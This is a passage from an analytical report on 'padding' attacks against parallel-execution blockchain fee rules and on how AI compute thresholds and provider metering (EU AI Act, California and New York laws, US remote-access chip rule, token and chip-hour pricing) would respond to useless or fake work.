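Under such a rule, any two of them in a block are charged one hour in total, and all three are charged two. Suppose one of the three is a fake added by the operator. The operator gains nothing only if the two honest transactions are still charged no more than one hour in total, so the fake must be charged at least one hour. But any of the three could be the fake, so each must be charged at least one hour. The charges would then total at least three hours, but the makespan is only two.

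The Shapley rule is therefore open to padding by operators as well as by users. Wadhwa and colleagues note that their proof depends on each transaction staying on one core until it finishes. If the cores could switch rapidly among the three transactions, all would finish in an hour and a half. Charging each for half an hour would then match the makespan without rewarding a fake transaction. But switching would not stop the earlier attack on time-proportional makespan, because the fake transaction in that attack delays the honest ones by locking their data.

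Their other impossibility result applies when users pay only for what they use (*α* = 0). A fake transaction that declares heavy use but uses nothing is then free to send. If adding one would lower another transaction's fee, that transaction's sender would add it, and if it would raise the fee, the operator would. So the only fees that resist both kinds of padding are those that don't depend on other transactions.

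The result is exact only if an idle fake is free. On Ethereum it would cost something, because every transaction uses gas. A fee could depend slightly on the rest of the block without making padding worthwhile, as long as the possible gain was less than the cost of sending the fake.

### Pricing each piece of data in advance

Acilan and colleagues recommend the weighted area rule. Its weights account for contention, but a transaction's gas is still fixed before the rest of the block is known. Because of this, EIP-1559 can set the price per unit as usual and keep its existing properties. Acilan and colleagues leave open how to set the weights, but suggest adjusting them between blocks with a formula like the one for the base fee.

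Wadhwa and colleagues develop this idea into an object-weighted mechanism ("object" is their word for a data item). Each item *o* has its own price, *pₒ*. For every item it uses, a transaction with running time *t* pays

*π* × *pₒ* × *t*,

where *π* is a multiplier that the user chooses to get priority. It is at least 1, so a user who offers no tip has a *π* of 1. For items that the transaction declares but doesn't use, it owes the fraction *α* of the price.

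After each block, every price changes according to

*p*′ = *p* × exp(*η* × (*U* − *U**) / *U**).

Here *U* is the total time the block's transactions reserved the item, *U\** is the target for *U*, and *η* sets how fast the price responds. For small changes, this is nearly the same as applying Ethereum's base fee formula to each item separately.

Fake transactions can't change prices in the current block, because earlier blocks have already set them. They can't lower the next block's prices either, since a fake transaction never reduces an item's recorded use. Lowering a price would require keeping honest transactions out. Wadhwa and colleagues leave that possibility aside, but the empty-block attack on EIP-1559 suggests that a block producer might sometimes find it worthwhile.

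An operator can still push a price up. It adds a fake that reserves a popular item in one block, and honest users pay more for that item in the next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this is unprofitable if

*α* ≥ *π* × *η* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

In this condition, *π* is the average multiplier among the transactions that use the item in the next block. The operator keeps a share *γ* of each fee, and the system burns the rest.

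For example, suppose an item's price is 1 and its target is 100 units of time, with *η* at 1/8, *π* at 5 and *γ* at one half. A fake that reserves the item for 10 units makes the next price 0.0125 higher than it would have been. Honest users then pay an extra 5 × 100 × 0.0125 = 6.25, of which the operator keeps 3.125. The fake pays 10*α*, and the operator loses the burned half, 5*α*. The operator breaks even when *α* is 0.625.

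A high *α* also penalises honest users. When *α* is 0.625, Alice's failed swap costs 3.5 instead of 1. Such failures would probably not be rare, since Wadhwa and colleagues cite a finding that 19.6% of the access lists users supplied on Ethereum were wrong.

### Testing the published values

Wadhwa and colleagues estimate how large *α* would have to be in practice by setting *η* to 1/8, assuming that the system burns half of every fee, and using three values of *π* that they attribute to Ethereum. The table compares their results with those for a system that burns only the base part of each fee, as EIP-1559 does.

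| *π* | Lowest safe *α*, half of each fee burned | Lowest safe *α*, only the base part burned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median) | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 5 (mean) | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 16 (95th percentile) | none (would need 2) | none (would need 1.875) |

Putting the true burned share into the published condition gives an impossible result at the mean, so the last column can't be calculated that way. A user with multiplier *π* pays a tip of *π* − 1 for every 1 that is burned, so *γ*/(1 − *γ*) equals *π* − 1. The lowest safe *α* would then be 0.03 at the median and 2.5 at the mean, but *α* can't exceed 1.

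But the published condition uses the same *γ* for honest transactions and for the fake. The operator's fake doesn't need a tip, so everything it pays is base fee, and the system burns all of it. In the numerical example, the operator would keep four-fifths of the extra 6.25, which is 5, and would lose the full 10*α*. The condition becomes

*α* ≥ *η* × (*π* − 1),

which gives 0.5 at the mean. On this point the mechanism is slightly safer than Wadhwa and colleagues calculated. With *α* at its maximum of 1, it can withstand an average multiplier of up to 9.

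The attack also depends on tips being multiples of the price. On Ethereum, a tip is a fixed amount per unit of gas, so a higher base fee doesn't increase the block producer's income. Fixed tips would also remove this motive from the object-weighted mechanism, for any value of *α*.

Other assumptions make the mechanism look safer than it is. The proof counts the operator's extra income from only one block. It also assumes that use of the item in that block meets the target, so the formula leaves the raised price unchanged and users pay it in the following block too. An operator who collected the fees from both blocks would gain twice as much, and the lowest safe *α* at the mean would double from 0.5 to 1. In reality, the higher price would probably put off some users and then fall back at a rate that depends on demand.

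The choice of *π* matters too. Wadhwa and colleagues consider the mean the most representative value for a typical block. But an operator can choose which item to attack, and would look for one whose users pay unusually high tips. The ratio of tips to base fees also changes over time. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the daily burn fell from about 150 ether in November 2025 to about 35 in January 2026, while the number of transactions reached a record. If tips fell proportionally less than the base fee, *π* went up.

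The values of *π* may not come from Ethereum. The database query that Wadhwa and colleagues published reads the tables *base.transactions* and *base.blocks*. Dune, the data service that runs such queries, says the first holds every transaction on Base, the low-fee network discussed earlier. Dune keeps Ethereum's transactions in a separate table, *ethereum.transactions*. Unless Wadhwa and colleagues ran a different query, their figures describe Base. The published query also doesn't calculate a 95th percentile, so the value of 16 must come from somewhere else.

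If the figures do describe Base, the other settings don't match them. Base divides its price adjustments by 1,000 where Ethereum divides by 8, so *η* would be 0.001. Base also sends its base fee to an account called the Base Fee Vault instead of burning it, according to Base's *L2 Execution Engine*.

The answer then depends on who eventually receives the money in that account. If the operator does, fakes cost it nothing, and no value of *α* is high enough. If the operator never does, the effect is the same as burning, and the lowest safe *α* at the mean is only 0.004. That figure covers only one block, though, and Base produces a block every fifth of a second. If one operator collected all the tips and demand stayed at the target, the extra income from a fake would exceed its full price after about 50 seconds.

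## What do governance rules ask a compute meter to count?

The fee designs discussed so far all charge for work done in a block. AI laws are based instead on the number of operations that went into a model, the cost of those operations, or the speed of the chips a customer can use. Padding a workload with useless computation normally raises the first two but doesn't affect the third, so it is a problem for only some of these laws.

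### Operations and speed

Most compute thresholds are in FLOP, a total that grows as a model trains. US export controls instead rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how many operations it can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled. On that comparison, TPP is the car's top speed, which doesn't depend on how far the car has been driven.

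Someone applying a FLOP threshold has to know what computation the chips performed, while someone applying a capacity limit can mostly rely on knowing how many chips there are, of what type, and who can use them.

### The European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops the model) must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

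A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer who kept metered compute just under 10²⁵ FLOP could still have its model designated.

The Act counts training compute separately for each model, regardless of how long the training took or how many data centres took part. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The Act's wider count covers any activity "intended to enhance" the model's abilities before its release. Examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes.

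Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning. The usual estimate, which counts only pre-training, would be 7 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. The Act counts all three, and the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is over it.

The word "intended" matters for padding because computation that serves no purpose is not meant to enhance the model, so on a plain reading it doesn't count. Erben and colleagues recommend a rule with a similar effect that counts everything that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and allows specific exclusions. But a meter on a chip records operations without recording their purpose, so somebody has to separate the useful ones from the rest, and normally only the developer can.

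A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. A meter has nothing to measure at that point, so it can only be used to check the estimate later.

The guidelines also allow an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. The 0.6% saving from the first Shapley example would fall well within that margin. To move a model across the threshold, a padder would usually need a much larger effect.

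The Act lets the Commission update the threshold as technology changes. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act kept the threshold at 10²⁵ and mainly addressed other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The wording seems to leave unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the original run towards its total.

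The heaviest duties also depend on revenue, and fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, grossed more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. None of these documents has to give the model's FLOP total, which the developer needs mainly to work out whether the law applies.

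New York's RAISE Act will be very similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 relied partly on training cost, with a threshold of 100 million dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators. The amended law uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars of revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

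Federal law could override both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for federal legislation to replace them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the two thresholds stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

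### When price was the meter

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used cost as well as computation to decide which models it covered. A model would have been covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

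The developer would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training started, regardless of what anyone was actually billed. In the notation used for blockchain fees, the number of units, *g*, would have depended on the developer's work, and the price, *p*, on the market.

This makes the threshold depend on chip rental prices. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars an hour, the run costs 140 million dollars and the law would have applied, but at 1.40 dollars the same run costs about 98 million and would not have been covered.

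Useless work could not have helped a developer under this test, because more chip-hours at a market price always cost more. It might have helped if the law had used the developer's actual bill. If a cloud provider charged by the Shapley rule and padding saved 10%, as in one of the examples above, a bill of $110 million would fall to $99 million. The law would then no longer cover the model, although its training had not changed. This case is hypothetical, but it is the most direct way that a flaw in a fee design could weaken a regulation.

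### The US limit on remote access

The newest of these rules does not count operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. In 2009 and again in 2014, it took the view that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that an exporter would have needed a licence to ship to it.

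A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to narrow the gap between controls on remote access and controls on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule measures chips, possibly because the licence is for the chips and not for the computing service.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will give certain companies direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a Group D:5 country, which is a country under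 a US arms embargo, such as China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by declining to ask.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

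*TPP* = *TFLOPS* × *bit length*,

where one TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, gives 2,400 TPP as the equivalent of 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The limit is therefore 750,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

Many chips work at several bit lengths and run faster on shorter numbers. For these chips, the highest TPP counts, according to the official technical note, which the customs broker Gomsa (2026) reproduces. The note also requires using the speed for dense calculations. Chip makers often advertise a higher speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some zeros. The H100's advertised sparse speed is twice its dense speed, so using the sparse speed would have halved the number of chips under the limit.

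SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* describes a newer Nvidia chip that reaches 2,500 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 153% more than the H100. That is consistent with 989 TFLOPS for the H100, or about 15,824 TPP, so the limit allows 758 H100s. The newer chip has 40,000 TPP, so 300 of them, just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the limit exactly.

### Which chips to add together

The 12,000,000 limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s, or about 7.9 million TPP, at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the rule applies; otherwise, neither site reaches the limit.

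Under a FLOP threshold, by contrast, the EU and California add together the same customer's operations at both sites if they contribute to one model, whether or not the sites are linked. The drawback is that a developer who uses several providers may be the only one who knows a model's total FLOP. A data centre can count its own chips, but a customer can spread its rentals over unconnected sites. Doing so would slow training, or make it impossible to train a single large model, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data.

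The count also depends on whether a data centre adds its customers together. The bureau's text refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers had 500 H100s each at one site, the first wording suggests that neither exceeds the limit, while the second suggests that they exceed it together. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and how the rule aggregates capacity key issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

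The count can change after the chips arrive. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the limit, the operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get one.

Under one exemption, the rule doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A chip count can't show what the chips are used for, so an operator who relies on the exemption also needs to know something about the customer's work.

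A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports cover chip shipments, not the computation the chips later do.

### The same chips under both kinds of rule

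At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in the state laws. By training for just over a year, a Chinese company could in principle produce a model above the EU threshold without its data centre needing a licence under the remote-access limit.

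Few developers would wait that long. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at the same efficiency would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the US limit. Even 10²⁵ operations would take more than four times the limit. So the capacity rule will usually apply first, but it also applies to a customer who rents 1,000 chips and leaves them idle.

The conversion between the two units depends on the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, and its TPP is practically the same for both. Under a FLOP threshold, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If the whole training run used 8-bit numbers at the same 40% efficiency, the 758 chips would reach 10²⁵ in about 193 days.

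| Rule | Limit | What the limit applies to | Period | Who must know or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A model, across all sites | All training before release | Provider notifies the Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; 500 million dollars of revenue for the heaviest duties | A model; revenue of the developer and its affiliates | All training and later modifications; previous year's revenue | Developer works out whether the law applies |
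| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP | Access for companies from listed countries, at one data centre or linked ones | None: capacity at any time | Chip supplier or data-centre operator applies for a licence |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars | A model | All training, at the market price when it starts | Developer estimates the cost |

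### Where useless work could matter

If a developer adds 2 × 10²⁴ pointless operations to a training run of 9 × 10²⁴, an additive meter reads 1.1 × 10²⁵, which puts the developer over the EU threshold with no benefit. The developer could ask to subtract the pointless operations, but it would have to show which ones they were. A dishonest developer has more to gain by describing real training as a failed experiment and leaving it out of the count, which requires no padding.

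A share-based meter is riskier under the EU and state laws because they count compute by model. If a throwaway job lowered the reading on the real job, as in the forum example, the model's total would be too low unless someone recognised that the two jobs belonged together.

Under the EU guidelines, a larger FLOP count can exempt a company from a provider's duties in one case. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴. If useless work had inflated the original figure to 4.5 × 10²⁴, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁴, and a modification of 1.2 × 10²⁴ would fall below it. The scheme is far-fetched because the original developer would pay for the useless work while another company benefited, and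 overstating the original figure would have the same effect at no cost.

Useless work can't change the TPP of a chip, so it can't bring a data centre under the US limit. On shared machines, it is harder to decide what counts as access. Suppose a customer can call on 2,000 H100s but keeps only 700 busy on average. The customer is far over the limit if access means the chips it can call on, but under it if access means average use. A regulator would need a usage meter only under the second definition.

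## How do providers meter and price AI training and inference?

Providers mostly sell computing power for training by the chip-hour and inference by the token, at prices they set themselves. Neither unit is a count of operations, so a bill has to be converted before it can be compared with a FLOP threshold. The conversion is uncertain enough that the same training run could come out above or below the threshold.

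### Chip-hours

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers reserve AI chips, usually in machines that hold eight. At the prices it introduced in July 2026, an H100 chip in the United States cost $5.191 an hour and a newer B300 cost $14.04, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A customer can reserve up to 64 machines for up to six months (AWS, 2026).

The customer pays for the whole reservation in advance, whether or not the chips are used. In an example on the pricing page, a customer reserves four machines for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early. The reservation fee still covers all 192 machine-hours, while a small separate charge for the operating system covers only the 188 used. Useless work on reserved chips therefore can't change the reservation fee.

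Customers can also rent machines on demand and pay for as long as they run. AWS sells spare machines, called Spot Instances, for up to 90% less than the on-demand price, according to its *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*. But AWS can take them back with two minutes' warning, as its *How Spot Instances work* explains.

### Tokens

Companies that run models for others usually charge by the token. OpenAI gives business customers this formula:

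*charge* = *I* × *rᵢ* + *C* × *r꜀* + *O* × *rₒ*.

Here *I* is the number of input tokens, *C* the number of cached input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens, and each *r* is the price per token of that type. The provider has recently processed the cached tokens and kept the intermediate results, so it doesn't have to process them again.

Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens, 40 per million output tokens and 0.20 per million cached tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Asking a question about a 100,000-token document and getting a 2,000-token answer therefore costs 0.88 dollars, or 0.10 if the document is already in the cache.

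This meter is additive across customers because the formula doesn't depend on what anyone else is running. But caching makes the price of a request depend on the same customer's earlier requests, so a useless request can lower the total bill. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a cache that lasts five minutes, and its table gives each cache read the same duration as the write before it, so a read seems to restart the five minutes. Suppose a customer has just stored the document and will ask another question in eight minutes. The cache will have expired by then, and the question will cost 0.88 dollars. If the customer also sends a throwaway question after four minutes, for about 0.02 dollars, the document stays in the cache and the real question costs 0.10, for a total of 0.12.

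The throwaway question serves only to cut the bill and get a faster reply, so it is user padding. But it may do the provider little harm, since it avoids processing the document again. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which would add $0.60 in this example. A dozen or so throwaway questions would keep the document cached for an hour for about $0.25.

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic gives a 50% discount for batch processing, which doesn't return answers immediately. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the same discount in September 2026, when a million output tokens from its GPT-6 Astra model cost $25 in batch mode, $50 at the standard rate and $100 in fast mode.

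### From a training bill to FLOP

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines, from the AI Office (2025), describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based formula is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the utilisation, the fraction of that peak they actually achieved. A bill for chip-hours gives *N* × *L*, and the chip maker publishes *H*. The customer or provider has to measure or assume *U*.

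The other formula needs no hardware data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. This approximation suits large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Erben and colleagues, who examine both approaches, discuss the difficulty of estimating compute for more complex designs.

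Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers' more detailed estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The main run used about 6 million chip-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, as for an H100, those hours could have produced 2.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. The hardware estimate then depends entirely on the utilisation:

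| Utilisation | Basis | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | What the developers' own estimate implies | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 38–43% | Reported for Meta's Llama 3.1 | 8.1–9.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | Used in the AI Office's examples | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| 56% | Measured in another training project | 1.20 × 10²⁵ |

The Llama range comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the 56% from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data. Both describe real training on H100s, so someone could honestly choose a figure above about 47%, which would put Apertus over the threshold. At 50%, the estimate exceeds the developers' figure by 58%, more than the 30% error margin in the guidelines.

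Using billed hours would probably make the estimate worse. The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and some other overheads, but a customer who reserves chips pays for those too. The developers say a realistic run, with overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, or about $46 million at AWS's US price for an H100. Applying 50% utilisation to all of those hours gives 1.57 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the developers' figure. Matching their figure would require a utilisation of 21%.

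The bill can also cover different work from what the threshold counts. The guidelines let developers leave out evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and calculations repeated to save memory, but all of these take chip time. A bill for one run, however, omits earlier training that the threshold includes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of the same 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, which adds about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the second formula. A bill for this stage alone would suggest a small model, although the total is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

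### Why tokens convert poorly into FLOP

Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A million tokens therefore take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but only 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 8-billion-parameter version. Converting a token bill into computation thus requires knowing the model's size, which the companies behind the leading closed models generally don't publish. Total size isn't enough for a mixture-of-experts model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Long texts also take more computation per token, because the model relates each new token to those before it. Cached tokens take much less.

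The amount of text in a token also varies. Anthropic estimates four characters per token in English but notes that the count changes with language and content, and other companies divide text into tokens differently.

Prices are a poor guide to how much computation a request uses. Fable 5.2's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, although each takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic. A GPT-6 Astra answer costs four times as much in fast mode as in batch mode, but there is no sign that the model does four times as much computation.

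Some invoices don't give the number of tokens. Customers who buy Claude through AWS see a single line of "consumption units" worth one cent each. At Fable 5.2's prices, 100 units could be 25,000 output tokens or 5 million cached tokens. Anthropic gives the customer a breakdown in a separate console, but a regulator with only the AWS invoice could not tell which the customer had used.

### One chip, many requests

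A chip that runs a language model usually answers many requests at once, a practice called batching. To produce one output token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Batching lets it read the parameters once and produce one token for each request (Zhu 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*).

Zhu models the time for one such step as a fixed part plus a part for each request. For a medium-sized model on two chips, the illustrative values are 10 milliseconds plus 0.12 per request, which give:

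| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per second, total | Machine time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.12 ms | 99 | 99 | 10.12 ms |
| 83 | 19.96 ms | 50 | 4,158 | 0.24 ms |
| 256 | 40.72 ms | 25 | 6,287 | 0.16 ms |

A request's share of machine time therefore depends heavily on how many others run beside it. This is the nearest counterpart in AI to parallel execution on a blockchain, and it creates the same metering problem. If a provider charged each of the 83 requests for the time it would take alone, the charges for one step would total 840 milliseconds, but the machine was busy for only 20. Acilan and colleagues' example of two one-hour jobs has the same mismatch.

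Batched requests that use the same model don't have to take turns, as they would under contention, and they share the time it takes to read the model. Each extra request slows the others by 0.12 milliseconds per step, but it also spreads the fixed 10 milliseconds across more requests.

The chip time attributable to a request depends on what else is in the batch, but the number of operations it needs stays about the same. A meter that counted FLOP could therefore remain additive, while one that divided up chip-hours would be share-based. Pricing by token avoids this choice, because the customer pays the same whatever else is in the batch and the provider bears the cost of half-empty batches. Large training runs mostly avoid it too, since the customer reserves whole machines.

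### A proposed spot market

Zhu proposes replacing the fixed 50% discount for customers who can wait with a spot price that the provider can revise every 15 minutes. Customers who need immediate answers would still pay a posted price. The provider would fill the remaining capacity with work that it can pause but has to finish by a deadline.

For each model, the best spot price in Zhu's analysis is

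*p* = ½ × (*π* + *c*),

where *π* is the posted price and *c* is what it costs the provider to produce one more spot token. This cost includes electricity and, when chips are scarce, the value of the other work they could have done. Suppose *π* is 0.80 dollars per million tokens. With chips to spare, *c* is close to zero and the spot price is about 0.40, the usual half-price discount. If scarcity raises *c* to 0.20, the price rises to 0.50. For work that can wait, *c* is based on the cheapest capacity available before the deadline, including a small cost for waiting.

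The models share chips, so a surge in demand for one raises the spot price of all of them. Immediate answers also use more capacity per token than answers that can wait. In the table above, guaranteeing 50 tokens per second limits the batch to 83 requests, while a batch of requests that can wait holds up to 256. Each immediate token therefore displaces about 1.5 tokens that could have waited.

Zhu tested the idea on a simulated week with 512 chips and three models. Software that set prices and moved chips between models raised profit by 7.4% over a fixed half-price discount, from $344,100 to $369,800. Changing prices alone raised profit by 2.7%. The combined gain was 2.5% on ordinary days and 38.4% on a day when the launch of a new model doubled demand for the largest model. Spot customers were better off overall, although their average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes.

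The simulated fleet, models and prices are illustrative, and the factor of one half comes from an assumption about what customers are willing to pay. More importantly for padding, Zhu assumes that spot customers don't time their requests to get a better price, so the simulation can't show how well the rule would resist manipulation by customers.

### A proposal to sell compressed text

In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) looks for a unit in which different companies' AI output could trade like electricity. He rejects FLOP because a buyer can't check how many operations a provider performed. He rejects tokens because each company counts them differently and buyers of some models can't count them without asking the provider.

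Xing (2026) disagrees, arguing in *AI Token Futures Market* that the token is already standard enough to trade, as crude oil is despite differences in quality. But Xing also reports that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold, which suggests that buyers don't yet treat them as interchangeable.

Sarantinos proposes charging for each kilobyte of output after a standard program has compressed it. Input and the model's hidden reasoning would be free. Compression is meant to discourage a form of operator padding that token billing rewards, where the seller's model gives long-winded answers to increase the bill. A sentence repeated a hundred times compresses to little more than the sentence itself, so the repetition adds almost nothing to the bill.

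However, compression removes repetition but not irrelevant text, so a new but pointless paragraph takes up about as much space as a useful one. Sarantinos concedes that the meter can't detect a slightly padded answer and relies on an independent "expert" to grade sellers' output. He also discloses that he is affiliated with a company developing a commercial version.

The unit would work poorly for compute governance, whatever its merits for trade, because a model could reason for hours and return a single word, and the meter would read almost zero. Senator Kelly's 10-kilobyte unit has a similar flaw.

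### How these prices differ from a base fee

Anyone can recalculate Ethereum's base fee from public data, but most prices for AI compute follow no public formula:

| Price | Who sets it | How often it changes | Effect of usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's base fee | A public formula | Every block | Use above the target raises it; use below lowers it |
| Tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic | The company | When the company decides | No published rule |
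| Reserved chips at AWS | AWS | Every few months | AWS considers supply and demand |
| Spot Instances at AWS | AWS | Gradually | AWS follows long-term trends in supply and demand |
| Zhu's spot price | The provider's software | Every 15 minutes | Forecasts and the queue of unfinished work affect it |
| Sarantinos' planned auctions | Bids from buyers and sellers | Every five minutes | Buyers' demand affects it through their bids |

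AWS's reservation prices respond to demand, but slowly. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that a machine with eight H200 chips went from 34.61 to 39.80 dollars an hour in most regions. The second increase of 2026, in July, added about 20%, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), and took the same machine to 47.76 dollars. Together, the two increases raised the price by 38%, whereas Ethereum's base fee can rise by 42% in three full blocks.

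Zhu's spot price is the closest to a base fee, because the software sets it before each period and heavier use tends to raise it. But the calculation relies on the provider's private forecasts and costs, so a customer could not check it. The provider also chooses the price to maximise its profit and keeps all the revenue, whereas Ethereum burns the base fee to remove that motive for raising the price.

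## Would padding work on a shared AI compute meter?

Padding would backfire on a shared AI pool that metered each job's own use, because useless work would raise both the bill and the reported total. It could lower a particular job's bill and metered use if the pool instead divided up elapsed time. Under either kind of meter, customers could also benefit from padding if heavier use earned them a reward, and people have already inflated their usage for such rewards. Apart from that evidence, this answer is inferred from blockchain fee theory, since nobody appears to have tested padding on an AI pool.

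### A pool with three slots

In a simple example, a pool of AI chips has three equal slots, each of which runs one job at a time. Jobs A and B, from different customers, start together and run for 10 hours while the third slot stays idle. A share-based meter splits the 10-hour makespan between the jobs in proportion to their running time, so each job's reading is 5 units. At $4 a unit, A's owner pays $20.

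A's owner now puts a useless 10-hour job in the idle slot, at $0.50 a unit. The makespan is still 10 hours, but three equal jobs share it, so each reading is 3.33 units. The owner pays $13.33 for A and $1.67 for the useless job, or $15 in total.

As with low-priced fakes on a blockchain, the saving depends on the useless job's low price. The owner's total rises from 5 units to 6.67, so if every unit cost $4, the owner would pay $26.67. But the useless job in the example costs 87.5% less per unit than A, which is a realistic discount for idle capacity, since AWS sells spare machines for up to 90% off.

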